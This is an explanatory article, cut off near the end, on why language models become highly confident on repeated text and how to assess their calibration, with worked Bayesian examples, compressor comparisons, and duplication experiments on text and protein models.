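# Why language models are so confident on repeated text, and how to judge their calibration on it

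## Confidence, calibration and three kinds of repetition

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Those probabilities change sharply when part of the text has appeared before. Take the input "I love oranges. I love oranges." After the first "I love", many words could follow, so "oranges" gets a small share of the probability. After the second, its share goes up because the input already contains an example of what comes next. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain a larger experiment. The researchers fed repeated sentences to a model with 750 million parameters and compared each word's probability in the first copy with its probability in later ones. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. The effect was similar for sentences from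 Wikipedia, sentences from books and sequences drawn at random from the vocabulary.

The more often a text is repeated, the closer the model's probability for the next word gets to 1. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, and the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. With longer passages, one earlier copy can be enough. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) presented passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories two to four times each to 100 people and to GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The people improved modestly with each presentation, while GPT-2 was about as accurate as they were on the first and nearly perfect from the second on.

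Whether such confidence is too high is a separate question from whether it is high, and answering it takes some vocabulary.

### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

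Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three tokens at logits 2, 0 and 0, the leading token gets 79% of the probability, and adding 3 to its logit raises that to 99%. So a part of the network can make the output far more confident by adding a fairly small number to one logit.

Confidence here means the probability of the most likely next token. Entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), describes the whole distribution. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and large when many tokens share it. Loss is −log p of the actual next token, so unlike confidence and entropy, it depends on which token that is. In natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, while a model that gave 0.99 to a wrong token has a loss of at least 4.6. Perplexity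 is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty in the right token every time.

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier positions in the input. A head gives each of those positions a weight, and the weights sum to 1. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Some of these heads, called induction heads, specialise in repeated text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an induction head given the sequence A B C A B puts its weight on the C after the first B, with help from heads in earlier layers.

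### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is usually explained with a weather forecaster. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites the statistician Dawid's 1982 requirement that, for every t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecaster gives a probability t of rain. For a language model, each position in a text is a "day", and it "rains" when the model's top token comes next. The model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the fraction of such predictions that come true, and underconfident if it is lower.

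A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and plots, for each bin, the average confidence against the share of predictions that were right. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. If 900 predictions average 60% confidence and are right 57% of the time, and another 100 average 99% and are right 95% of the time, the ECE is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 percentage points.

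This number covers only the top token. *Full-ECE* (2024) argues that the other tokens' probabilities matter too, because text generation samples from the entire distribution. A model can also be well calibrated without being good at prediction. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the example of a model that ignores its input and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language, which makes it perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. They also derive that a fully calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy, so a gap between the two is a sign of miscalibration.

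Two models can be equally confident but differ widely in accuracy, so judging their calibration requires checking their answers. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 answered practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

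A calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 0.99 will make one error on average, but chance alone produces two or more errors about 26% of the time and three or more about 8% of the time. The probability falls below the customary 5% only at four or more errors, where it is about 2%. If we call a model overconfident only when it makes at least four errors, we will miss one whose true error rate is 2%, double its stated rate, about six times in seven. A sample with no errors is also weak evidence of calibration, because a model that is right only 97% of the time will make 100 predictions without an error about once in twenty tries. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.7 points on samples of this size, because the formula counts chance deviations in either direction as error.

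Ten thousand independent predictions would be enough to judge a model's calibration, but predictions from the same passage are not independent, because one misread passage can produce a run of errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore calculated their error ranges by resampling whole source texts, keeping all the predictions from each text together.

### Three kinds of repetition

"Repeated text" can mean copies in the input, copies in the training data or copies in the test data.

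An in-context repeat is a passage that occurs again within the same input, like the sentence about oranges. Even if the passage wasn't in the training data, the model can predict the second occurrence by copying what followed the same words the first time. The question is how confident the model should be in that copied prediction.

A training duplicate is a passage repeated in the data the model learned from. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found an extreme case in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, where a garbled 61-word passage of wedding-design advice occurs 61,036 times in the training portion. A model trained on that data may complete the passage confidently from its opening words, even with no earlier copy in the input. Duplication increases this kind of memorisation, the storage of a specific training passage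 in the model's weights. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in C4, a model memorised 3.6% after ordinary training and 1.2% after training on data without exact duplicates. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still counts repetition among the strongest influences on what models memorise. Deduplication never removes every repeat, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies those that remain by training models on data in which a fixed tenth of the tokens are repeats.

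A test-set duplicate is an item that occurs more than once in the data used for evaluation. For example, C4's validation portion contains the same wedding passage 61 times. Averaging a score over that portion counts a single prediction problem 61 times, which can distort the measured calibration error as easily as the measured accuracy, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

The wedding passage is also an example of contamination, the presence of evaluation items in the training data. Contamination differs from test-set duplication because a test set with no internal duplicates can still be contaminated. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) audited TMMLU+, an existing set of questions in the same field, and found 136 of the 20,160 TMMLU+ test items word for word in the portions meant for training, validation or worked examples. If a model is trained on those portions, its test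 score is partly based on questions it has already seen.

In practice the categories overlap. If someone pastes the wedding passage twice into a prompt for a model trained on C4, high confidence on the second copy could come from copying, memorisation or both, and the probability alone is not enough to tell which.

### What an exact repeat cannot show

Xu and colleagues suggested that their model might be "too confident" in the earlier context and had learned a shortcut, copying the next token directly. They may be right, but a rise in probability is not evidence of this. When an experimenter pastes the same sentence in twice, every token of the second copy matches its counterpart in the first, so copying is always right. A model that copies with probability 0.99 throughout an exact repeat is 100% accurate, which makes it underconfident by one percentage point. Comparing loss with entropy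 also shows underconfidence, because the average loss is 0.01, while the entropy of a distribution with 0.99 on one token is higher, at least 0.056.

Two models could both assign a probability of 0.99 to the copied token throughout an exact repeat. One might do so whenever the last few words match something earlier, and the other only where texts of that kind actually do continue as before. Their scores on exact repeats would be identical, although only the first model has a fault. Telling them apart requires passages in which the second copy might differ from the first, and these are common in real text. For example, the near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in C4 include two flight advertisements with almost the same wording but different countries, dates and cities. If one followed the other in a single input, copying would be right for most of the second advertisement but wrong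 at the name of the city. A confidence of 0.99 in the old city name would be evidence of overconfidence, though establishing it would require counting the model's hits and misses over many such predictions.

In an exact repeat, the right token is always there to copy, but the model still has to find it. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each failed to reproduce a substantial share of the test strings, even though the strings were well within their input limits. The strings were deliberately hard, with many repeated stretches inside them. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some tokens at random. The models copied the string correctly less often when more blocks survived intact. The researchers attribute this to the models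 matching local context, which is ambiguous when the same few symbols precede different continuations. The test scored finished outputs, not probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the models were confident when they went wrong. "Copying is always right" remains a good approximation for ordinary prose, where a stretch of several words seldom has two different continuations in the same input.

### Calibrated on average

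There is some reason to expect language models' confidence to be about right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier studies to describe base models, which have only been pretrained on text, as typically calibrated on next tokens. Their own experiments concern the meaning of whole answers, but they also offer an explanation for next-token calibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, taking some probability off the top choice whenever confidence is 70% would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its confidence exactly when no correction of this type can reduce its loss. Pretraining reduces loss, so it should not leave such easy gains behind. They acknowledge that this last step is an assumption, though it is a modest one because it does not require the model to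 be the best possible.

Direct measurements agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the top-token ECE of 23 base models on 96 web texts from August 2026, too recent for the models to have trained on, with roughly 90,000 predictions per model. The ECE was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for the ten Pythia models, which many studies of copying use, and between 0.6 and 1.3 for the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which have up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also adjusted the output probabilities of 45 models to improve their predictions, which reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. They caution that this small gain does not set an upper limit on the remaining miscalibration, because a better correction might reduce the loss further.

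Training after pretraining can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues also found many chat-tuned models overconfident. So a result about repeated text in a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

For repeated text, the larger difficulty is that all these figures are averages. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals. These errors can cancel, so the model can be perfectly calibrated overall. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial data set with one cluster each of overconfident, underconfident and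 calibrated predictions, and the reliability diagram for the whole set looked close to perfect. They also examined twelve language models on four benchmarks and found real cases of the same pattern, which was pronounced for some combinations of model and benchmark and nearly absent for others.

Miscalibration on a subset can also go unnoticed in the overall ECE because the subset is small. Xu and colleagues report a rate of 0.02% for back-to-back sentence repeats in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If repeats made up that share of the tokens in a test, and a model overstated its confidence by 50 percentage points on every one of them, the overall ECE would change by at most 0.01 percentage points. The theoretical argument from Nakkiran and colleagues is also weaker for small subsets. It requires the tested text to be a reasonably large part of the training data, because otherwise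 correcting the model's confidence on that text would reduce the pretraining loss very little. Names and set phrases recur constantly in long documents, so they probably meet this condition, but whole sentences repeated back to back may well not.

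## How confident a predictor should be when text repeats

Suppose the last few words of a document match an earlier passage. The writer may be copying that passage, in which case the next word will probably match too. The match may also be a coincidence, since writers often reuse common phrases, in which case the earlier passage helps little in predicting the next word. A calibrated predictor's confidence should lie between what these two explanations imply, at a point determined by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

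### Copy or coincidence

Let r be the chance, before any tokens have matched, that the new passage is a copy of the earlier one. Let q be the chance that a token of unrelated text matches the earlier passage, and let e be the chance per token that a copy departs from its source, for example because the writer changed a word.

At the start, the odds of a copy are r/(1 − r). A true copy produces a matching token with probability 1 − e, and unrelated text does so with probability q, so every match multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/q. Since e is small, this is close to 1/q, and after k matching tokens

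odds of a copy = r/(1 − r) × (1/q)^k

If P is the same quantity expressed as a probability, odds/(1 + odds), then the chance that the next token matches is

P × (1 − e) + (1 − P) × q

If r = 0.001, q = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the odds of a copy start at about 1 to 1,000, and each matching token multiplies them by about ten.

| Matching tokens so far | Odds of a copy | Chance that the next token matches |
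|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | even | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.99 |

Most of the rise happens within two tokens, from 0.18 to 0.91, so a jump in confidence soon after a repeat begins may be appropriate. But a model that is 90% confident after three matches is overconfident, because copying at that point is right only 55% of the time.

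The last column never exceeds 0.99, however many tokens match, because even text that is certainly a copy departs from its source once in a hundred tokens. A predictor whose confidence averages more than 0.99 is therefore overconfident. A single prediction of 0.9999 can still be justified, because departures tend to cluster in predictable places, like the city names in the flight advertisements from C4. For example, all the departures might fall on one token in twenty, with the copy departing from its source at 20% of those tokens. A predictor that recognises these places should be 80% confident there and almost certain everywhere else, which still averages 0.99.

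A mismatch lowers the odds of a copy by a factor of 90, because a true copy produces one with probability e and unrelated text with probability 1 − q. One mismatch therefore cancels about two matches. If it comes after five matches, the odds drop from 100:1 to roughly even, and the chance that the next token matches falls to 0.57. After ten matches, the odds are so high that one mismatch hardly matters. This assumes the copy resumes after the changed word. If the mismatch marks the end of the copied passage, the predictor should stop relying on the earlier text, but one mismatch is often not enough to distinguish the two cases.

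### What a match is worth

The value of q varies from token to token and is roughly the probability that the token would have had without copying. The evidence for a copy therefore depends on how unlikely the matching stretch was, and its length in tokens is only a rough guide to that. In a stock phrase where q is 0.5, each match just doubles the odds of a copy. After five matches, the chance of a copy is still only 3%, and the next token matches with probability 0.52, almost entirely because the phrase is predictable anyway. In a string of rare names or arbitrary digits where q is 0.001, two matches are enough to raise the probability of another match to 0.99.

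The calculation also assumes that a passage is either a copy or unrelated text. Sometimes the same context recurs with no copying at all, and what follows it is partly random. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied this case with Markov chains, artificial sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last few tokens. In the simpler of their two settings, every context has its own independent set of probabilities, and the best possible prediction for token m is

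(α + N(m)) / (α|V| + N)

Here N is the number of times the context has occurred, N(m) is the number of times m followed it, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The constant α reflects how evenly a typical context spreads its probability over the tokens. With a vocabulary of three tokens and α = 1, a token that followed the context on its only earlier occurrence should get a probability of 0.5, and reaching 0.99 would take 197 occurrences, all with the same continuation. With α = 0.01, which means that most contexts strongly favour one continuation, a single occurrence is enough for 0.98. So the right confidence after one earlier example can range from modest to near certain, depending on the kind of text.

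Small transformers can learn to make such judgements. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can give each earlier context a weight that grows exponentially with the number of tokens it shares with the current one, the same form as (1/q)^k. A marker at the start of the sequence can supply the constant α. When they trained transformers on these sequences, the models developed the predicted attention patterns and, in the simpler setting, matched the best possible predictor. Natural text is far messier, but *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found similar behaviour in Mistral-7B, where copying heads give an earlier passage more weight when the match is longer. This doesn't establish that the weights are the right size for calibrated predictions.

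### The cost of exceeding the ceiling

If copying is right 99% of the time, how much does it hurt to predict 0.9999? Treat the next token as having two outcomes, match or no match. A predictor that gives the match a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of

−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. For a prediction of 0.9999 the same sum comes to about 0.092 nats, nearly two thirds more. Almost all of it comes from the one token in a hundred that doesn't match, where the loss is 9.2 nats.

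Too little confidence also increases the loss. When the true probability is 0.99, predicting 0.94 gives an average loss of about 0.09 nats, roughly the same as predicting 0.9999. Their expected calibration errors are very different, because 0.94 is five percentage points too low while 0.9999 is only one point too high. Near certainty, a small calibration error in percentage points can accompany a substantial loss, so both are worth reporting.

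On exact repeats, where copying is always right, a prediction of 0.9999 has a lower loss than one of 0.99. The two have equal loss when copies differ from their source about once in 460 tokens. Web page copies made by software may well differ less often than that, while quotations from memory surely differ more often, so no single cap on confidence suits both.

### How often text repeats

Published figures on repetition differ widely because they count different things. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have appeared earlier in their 4,000-token context. This counts single tokens, so it includes every comma and every "the" after the first. The figure measures how often the right token is somewhere in the input, but a predictor still has to identify which token that is.

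A stricter count requires the preceding token to match too. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, found that 31.7% of positions in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, complete a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the same input window. For example, if "public static" appears twice, the second "static" counts. When they also counted pairs of similar tokens, the share rose to 52.5%.

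The 31.7% counts only the successes of copying, so it isn't a success rate. If "public" occurs again and a new word follows it, a copying rule would have wrongly predicted "static", but that position isn't counted. To get a success rate, we have to divide by the share of positions where the preceding token had occurred before. If we use the 60% from FineWeb-Edu as an estimate of that share, some earlier occurrence had the right continuation in about 53% of those cases. This figure is rough because it combines two collections. It also overstates how often copying would succeed, because a copying rule has to choose one continuation, and a common word like "of" may already have had twenty different ones.

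Even so, 53% is far above the table's 0.11 after one matching token. One reason is that many pairs, such as "of the", are common in any text, which makes q larger than 0.1. The other is that writers repeat names and short phrases far more often than whole passages, so r should be higher for them.

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured how much more likely a word is to appear when it has already appeared. He split Associated Press news stories into halves and asked how often a word from the first half reappeared in the second. In the 1990 stories, the name "Noriega" appeared in 0.79% of all second halves, but in 71% of those whose first half had mentioned it. For "hostages" the figures were 1.5% and 56%. If mentions were independent, a word with probability p of appearing once would appear twice with probability p². For "Noriega", Church put p at about 0.006 and the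 chance of two mentions at about 0.75p, which is about 125 times p².

The effect depends on more than a word's rarity. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in these stories, but a mention in the first half of a story raised the chance of another in the second half to 27% for "Kennedy" and only 4.9% for "except". Church found that a word's overall frequency strongly affected the chance of a first mention but hardly affected the chance of a second. Names and technical terms were much more likely to recur than function words and ordinary first names such as "John". These probabilities are for a word appearing anywhere in half a news story, so they can't be used directly as next-token probabilities, but they suggest that a predictor with one fixed r for all words would be underconfident about names and overconfident about words like "except".

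### Predicting from the longest match

One can measure how often a match leads to the right next token by building a predictor that only looks up matches. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) did this in *Infini-gram*, using 360 billion tokens from the Pile. For each position in a test document, their program finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the collection. It then gives each possible next token a probability equal to the share of times that token followed the stretch in the collection. They counted a prediction as right if it gave the actual token a probability above 0.5.

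The program was right at 47% of positions, compared with 29% for a version that looked back at most four tokens. The median match was only six tokens long. When at least 15 tokens matched, accuracy was above 75%. Accuracy depended little on how many times the matching stretch occurred in the collection.

At more than half of all positions, the collection contained only one continuation. The program gives that token a probability of 1, but it was right only 75% of the time, so it was overconfident by 25 percentage points. Its loss is also infinite whenever a different token comes next. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't use the program alone. They took a weighted average of its prediction and a neural model's, with a separate weight for positions with a single continuation, and tuned both weights on held-out text. Averaging lowered the program's confidence and reduced the perplexity of Llama-2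 70B, a model from 2023, from 4.65 to 4.20 on the Pile's test set.

A 15-token match is much less reliable here than a five-token match in the worked example, for two reasons. First, the example compares the new text with one earlier passage, whereas the program picks the best match from 360 billion starting points, so it is far more likely to find a coincidence. If unrelated text matches each token with probability 0.1, a collection of that size should contain about 36 accidental ten-token matches, while an input of 4,000 tokens should contain only 0.04 accidental five-token matches. Five matching tokens within a prompt can therefore be better evidence of copying than ten in a huge collection. Second, Liu and colleagues had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts, to stop the program from finding the test document itself. This also removed many of the true copies, for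 which a long match would have been most reliable.

### How file compressors set their confidence

Designers of file compressors have worked on the same problem for decades. A compressor predicts each symbol and gives likely symbols short codes. A symbol with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so badly calibrated predictions make the file larger. This code length is the usual language-model loss in different units.

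*Data Compression Explained*, an online book by the programmer Matt Mahoney, describes several ways to set a predictor's confidence when text repeats. PPM compressors find the longest context that has occurred before and predict from what followed it, but reserve an "escape" probability for something new. Early versions set this probability by formula. One formula was optimal under certain assumptions, including that the statistics of the source never change, but real files often violate them. Modern versions compress better because they learn the escape probability from how often something new follows. The compressor ppmd treats contexts with only one continuation so far as a separate case. The infini-gram program is always certain in such contexts.

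Other compressors contain a match model, which finds the last occurrence of the current context and predicts whatever came next there. In ZPAQ, after a match of L bytes, the match model expects the next bit to agree with probability 1 − 1/(8L). After 20 matching bytes this is 0.994 per bit, which works out to about 0.95 for the next character, since a byte has eight bits, and about 0.83 for a four-character token. The worked example is more confident, giving 0.98 after five tokens, which is also around 20 characters in English. ZPAQ's rule is cautious partly because it has to work for every type of file, and a later stage combines its prediction with those of other models, adjusting their weights according to how well each has done. The related PAQ compressors instead learn a probability for each match length from the outcomes so far.

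Compressor design also shows how confident a predictor can be when e is unknown. Suppose a copy has matched its source 100 times in a row. The Krichevski-Trofimov estimator, a standard rule for predicting from counts, gives a 0.5% chance that the next token will depart from the source. Mahoney describes a second rule, designed for runs without exceptions, that gives 0.05%. The second rule saves space on long unbroken runs but uses about one extra bit when a run breaks. Both rules are reasonable, though the first implies a confidence of 0.995 and the second 0.9995. The ceiling of 0.99 applies only when e is known to be 0.01. A predictor that has to estimate e from the text should become more confident as an exact copy goes on, so probabilities very close to 1 after dozens of perfect repetitions, like those Yan and colleagues observed, can be justified.

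Many of these compressors also correct their own calibration as they run. A stage called secondary symbol estimation looks up each prediction in a table and outputs a corrected one. Initially the output equals the input. After each bit, the program moves the nearest table entries slightly towards the actual outcome, typically reducing the error by about 1%. If predictions of 0.999 come true only 98% of the time, the entry for 0.999 gradually falls to about 0.98. The table has finer steps near 0 and 1, where small differences in probability have a large effect on the loss, as they do with copied text. A language model with fixed weights has no such table, so its confidence on a repeat depends on what it learned in training and what it can infer from the input.

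## Measuring a model's confidence on exact and altered repeats

The most direct way to find out what a model has learned about repeats is to duplicate a passage and compare the predictions on the two copies. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a sequence of n tokens, either a natural passage or tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
2. Put two copies of it back to back in one input.
3. At each position, record the loss, the entropy, the model's confidence and whether its top token was right.
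4. Compare position i with position n + i, which holds the same token in the second copy, and average the differences over many sequences.

Even an ideal predictor does badly on the first token of the second copy, because nothing yet signals that a repeat has begun. The loss on that token should therefore be recorded separately. In a copy of 100 tokens, a loss of 10 nats on the first token adds 0.1 nats to the average, about ten times the per-token loss of a model that assigns each copied token a probability of 0.99.

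Models also tend to predict better with more context, so the second half of an input may be easier to predict even without repetition. To measure this effect, one can replace the first copy with a different passage of the same length and type, then record the loss on the unchanged second half again.

A single perplexity for the whole input hides most of the effect of repetition. Suppose the average loss is 3 nats per token on the first copy, a perplexity of 20.1, and 0.01 nats on the second, a perplexity of 1.01. The average over both copies is about 1.5 nats, a perplexity of 4.5, which an ordinary, fairly predictable text could also have. If the loss on the second copy were zero, the perplexity of the whole input would be the square root of the first copy's perplexity.

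### Why random tokens matter

A model may find the second copy of a natural passage easy to predict because it is copying the first, because it has picked up the topic and style, or because it memorised the passage in training and needed a long stretch of it before the memorised continuation became likely. Random tokens rule out the last two explanations. A fresh random sequence of 50 tokens has no topic or grammar, and it has almost certainly never occurred in any training data, so the model cannot have memorised it. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the lowest expected loss on the first copy is ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats per token. If the loss on the second copy is near zero, the model must be using information from the first.

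Random tokens also make the ideal confidence easy to work out. The chance q of an accidental match is about 1 in 50,000, so each matching token multiplies the odds of a copy by about 50,000. Even if only one passage in a thousand were a copy, a single match would raise the odds to about 50 to 1 in favor of a copy. A good predictor should therefore be highly confident here from the second token on.

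Random tokens look nothing like ordinary input, so testing on them can show that a model copies, but not how much copying contributes to its predictions on ordinary prose, where grammar and topic also help. It is worth testing on both random tokens and ordinary prose.

Without such a control, low perplexity is easy to misread. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested whether perplexity could identify the outputs of a DNA model that reproduced its training data. Outputs that met a strict criterion for matching the training data had a median perplexity of 1.079, while the others had a lower median of 1.008. The researchers then took the lowest-perplexity output from each of 27 runs. None met the criterion, and 26 failed at least one check for repetitive or overly simple sequence. The model was most confident when its output was repetitive, so searching for memorised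 passages by low perplexity would have turned up the wrong outputs.

### People and GPT-2 on the same passages

Vaidya and colleagues gave a version of the duplication test to people and to GPT-2 Small. The participants saw one word at a time, each for 0.4 seconds. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they had to predict the next word, with the previous ten words on the screen. They had been told that the text would repeat but not where. To make the comparison fair, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict whole words instead of fragments.

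On the first presentation, people and GPT-2 tended to guess the same words correctly. For one passage shown three times, the correlation between the share of people who guessed a word and GPT-2's accuracy on it fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

Vaidya and colleagues conclude that humans and language models rely on very different kinds of memory. The correlations alone are weak support for this, because a correlation requires both sets of scores to vary, and a model's scores hardly vary when it gets nearly every word right. The gap in accuracy from the second presentation on is better evidence. So is a follow-up experiment in which the researchers altered the attention heads in one middle layer of GPT-2 to favour recent words. This brought the model's accuracy on repeats closer to the human level, reducing the squared difference between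 the two by about 40% on prompts the researchers had not used for fitting.

Copying is always right in an exact repeat, so none of this makes GPT-2 overconfident. The experiment also recorded accuracy, not probability, so a model that gave every correct word a probability of 0.6 would score the same as one that gave it 0.9999, although the first would be badly underconfident. The third step of the procedure therefore includes loss and entropy, which researchers have also recorded on duplicated text in work on entropy neurons.

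### Doubled proteins

Some of the most thorough duplication tests come from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are only 20 common kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, as a token. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) doubled protein sequences and measured how several of these models responded.

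Kantroo and colleagues mainly studied ESM2, a masked model that predicts a hidden residue from everything on both sides of it, whereas GPT-2 uses only what came before. Researchers compute a masked model's pseudo-perplexity by hiding each residue in turn, recording the loss on it, and taking the exponential of the average loss. Uniform guessing among 20 amino acids gives a pseudo-perplexity of 20. When the team doubled a sequence, ESM2's pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1, even for random strings of amino acids, which ESM2 could not have learned from any natural protein.

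The figure looks more dramatic than the 4.5 in the example above, but the copying is not necessarily stronger. When ESM2 predicts a hidden residue in the first copy, it can copy the answer from the second, so both halves are easy to predict. ProGen2, another protein model in the comparison, works from left to right and can only copy once the second half begins. If a random sequence has a perplexity of 20, perfect copying would lower the perplexity over both halves to 1 for a masked model, but only to 4.5 for a left-to-right model. A fair comparison between the two designs has to use only the second half.

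The other two models are not transformers. CARP is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions and passes information along the sequence layer by layer. Its pseudo-perplexity collapsed only for sequences shorter than about 70 residues. In a doubled sequence, each residue's copy is one full sequence length away, so CARP must carry information further as sequences get longer, whereas attention can retrieve a token from any distance in one step. LC-PLM is a state-space model, which carries information along the sequence in a running summary of fixed size. Kantroo and colleagues concluded that transformers were particularly prone to the effect. The collapse therefore depends partly on network design, though CARP's results on short sequences show that it can happen without attention.

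Natural repeats have a milder effect. *GeneZip* (2026) compared two DNA models' perplexity inside natural repeats with their perplexity at matched positions elsewhere in the same sequence. In tandem repeats, where short units directly follow one another, perplexity was 0.69 to 0.71 times the perplexity at the matched positions in human DNA, and 0.54 to 0.56 times in mouse DNA. The loss per prediction was therefore roughly 0.35 nats lower in human repeats and 0.6 nats lower in mouse repeats. Natural repeats have often accumulated mutations, so a copying rule would make mistakes on them.

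### Changing one residue

On an exact repeat, blind copying can look the same as a sensible weighing of the evidence. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing a token in one copy and having the model predict the token at the same place in the other. The model can either follow the altered copy or keep the prediction it would have made without seeing that copy.

Kantroo and colleagues ran this altered-repeat test on ESM2. Given a single copy of a protein sequence, ESM2 predicted tryptophan at one position. When the researchers added a second copy with lysine at that position, ESM2 predicted lysine instead. Lysine is chemically very different from tryptophan, which is bulky, mostly water-repelling and lacks lysine's positive charge. The researchers extended the test to thousands of protein domains (sections of a protein that fold as a unit) and found that looking up the other copy could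 override what the model had learned about proteins. The unusually high likelihoods also persisted when the two copies did not match exactly.

Whether the switch was a mistake depends on how often copies differ. Suppose the surrounding sequence alone justifies a probability of 0.95 for tryptophan and 0.001 for lysine, and the other copy has lysine. If copies differ at 1% of their residues, with every replacement equally likely, Bayes' rule makes lysine about twice as probable as tryptophan. Switching to lysine is then correct, but a confidence far above two thirds would be too high. If copies differ at 25% of their residues, tryptophan is still the better prediction, by about 17 to 1.

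The copies in natural protein repeats often differ. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, searched 10 million protein sequences for segments that occur twice. After filtering, they had 5,317 proteins with identical copies and 17,939 with approximate ones, even though they discarded every pair in which more than half of the residues had changed. So the predictions of a model trained on natural proteins should be uncertain about whether two similar segments match everywhere. They should be less uncertain after a long stretch without a difference, as in a doubled sequence.

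Pomerants and colleagues tested two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Both predicted more than 99% of hidden residues correctly when the copies were identical, in random as well as natural sequences. With approximate copies, accuracy was about 79%. When the copies also differed by inserted or deleted residues, which shift the alignment, ESM-3 was right 43% of the time and ESM-C 48%. Accuracy on approximate copies depended heavily on the length of the repeat, as ESM-3's results show:

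| Residues changed between copies | 1–10 residues long | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 25–50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

The Bayesian calculation predicts this pattern, since a long repeat has enough matches to outweigh its mismatches. In a separate experiment, the researchers gradually mutated one copy of each repeat and measured how much the model's induction heads contributed to the right answer. The contribution dropped sharply once about 30–40% of the residues had changed in a 10-residue repeat, about 70% in a 20-residue repeat, and 75–80% in a 30-residue repeat.

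These models evidently need more than a slight resemblance before they copy. But the accuracy figures can't show whether the models are overconfident, because Pomerants and colleagues hid only residues that were the same in both copies. They chose residues next to a change to make the lookup harder, but copying still always gave the right answer. A calibration test would also have to hide residues at the changed positions.

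### Why certainty spoils a fitness score

Biologists have a practical reason to worry about repeats. They use protein models to estimate fitness, meaning how well a protein works, by comparing the probabilities of the original and mutated sequences. The usual score for a mutation is a log-likelihood ratio:

ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

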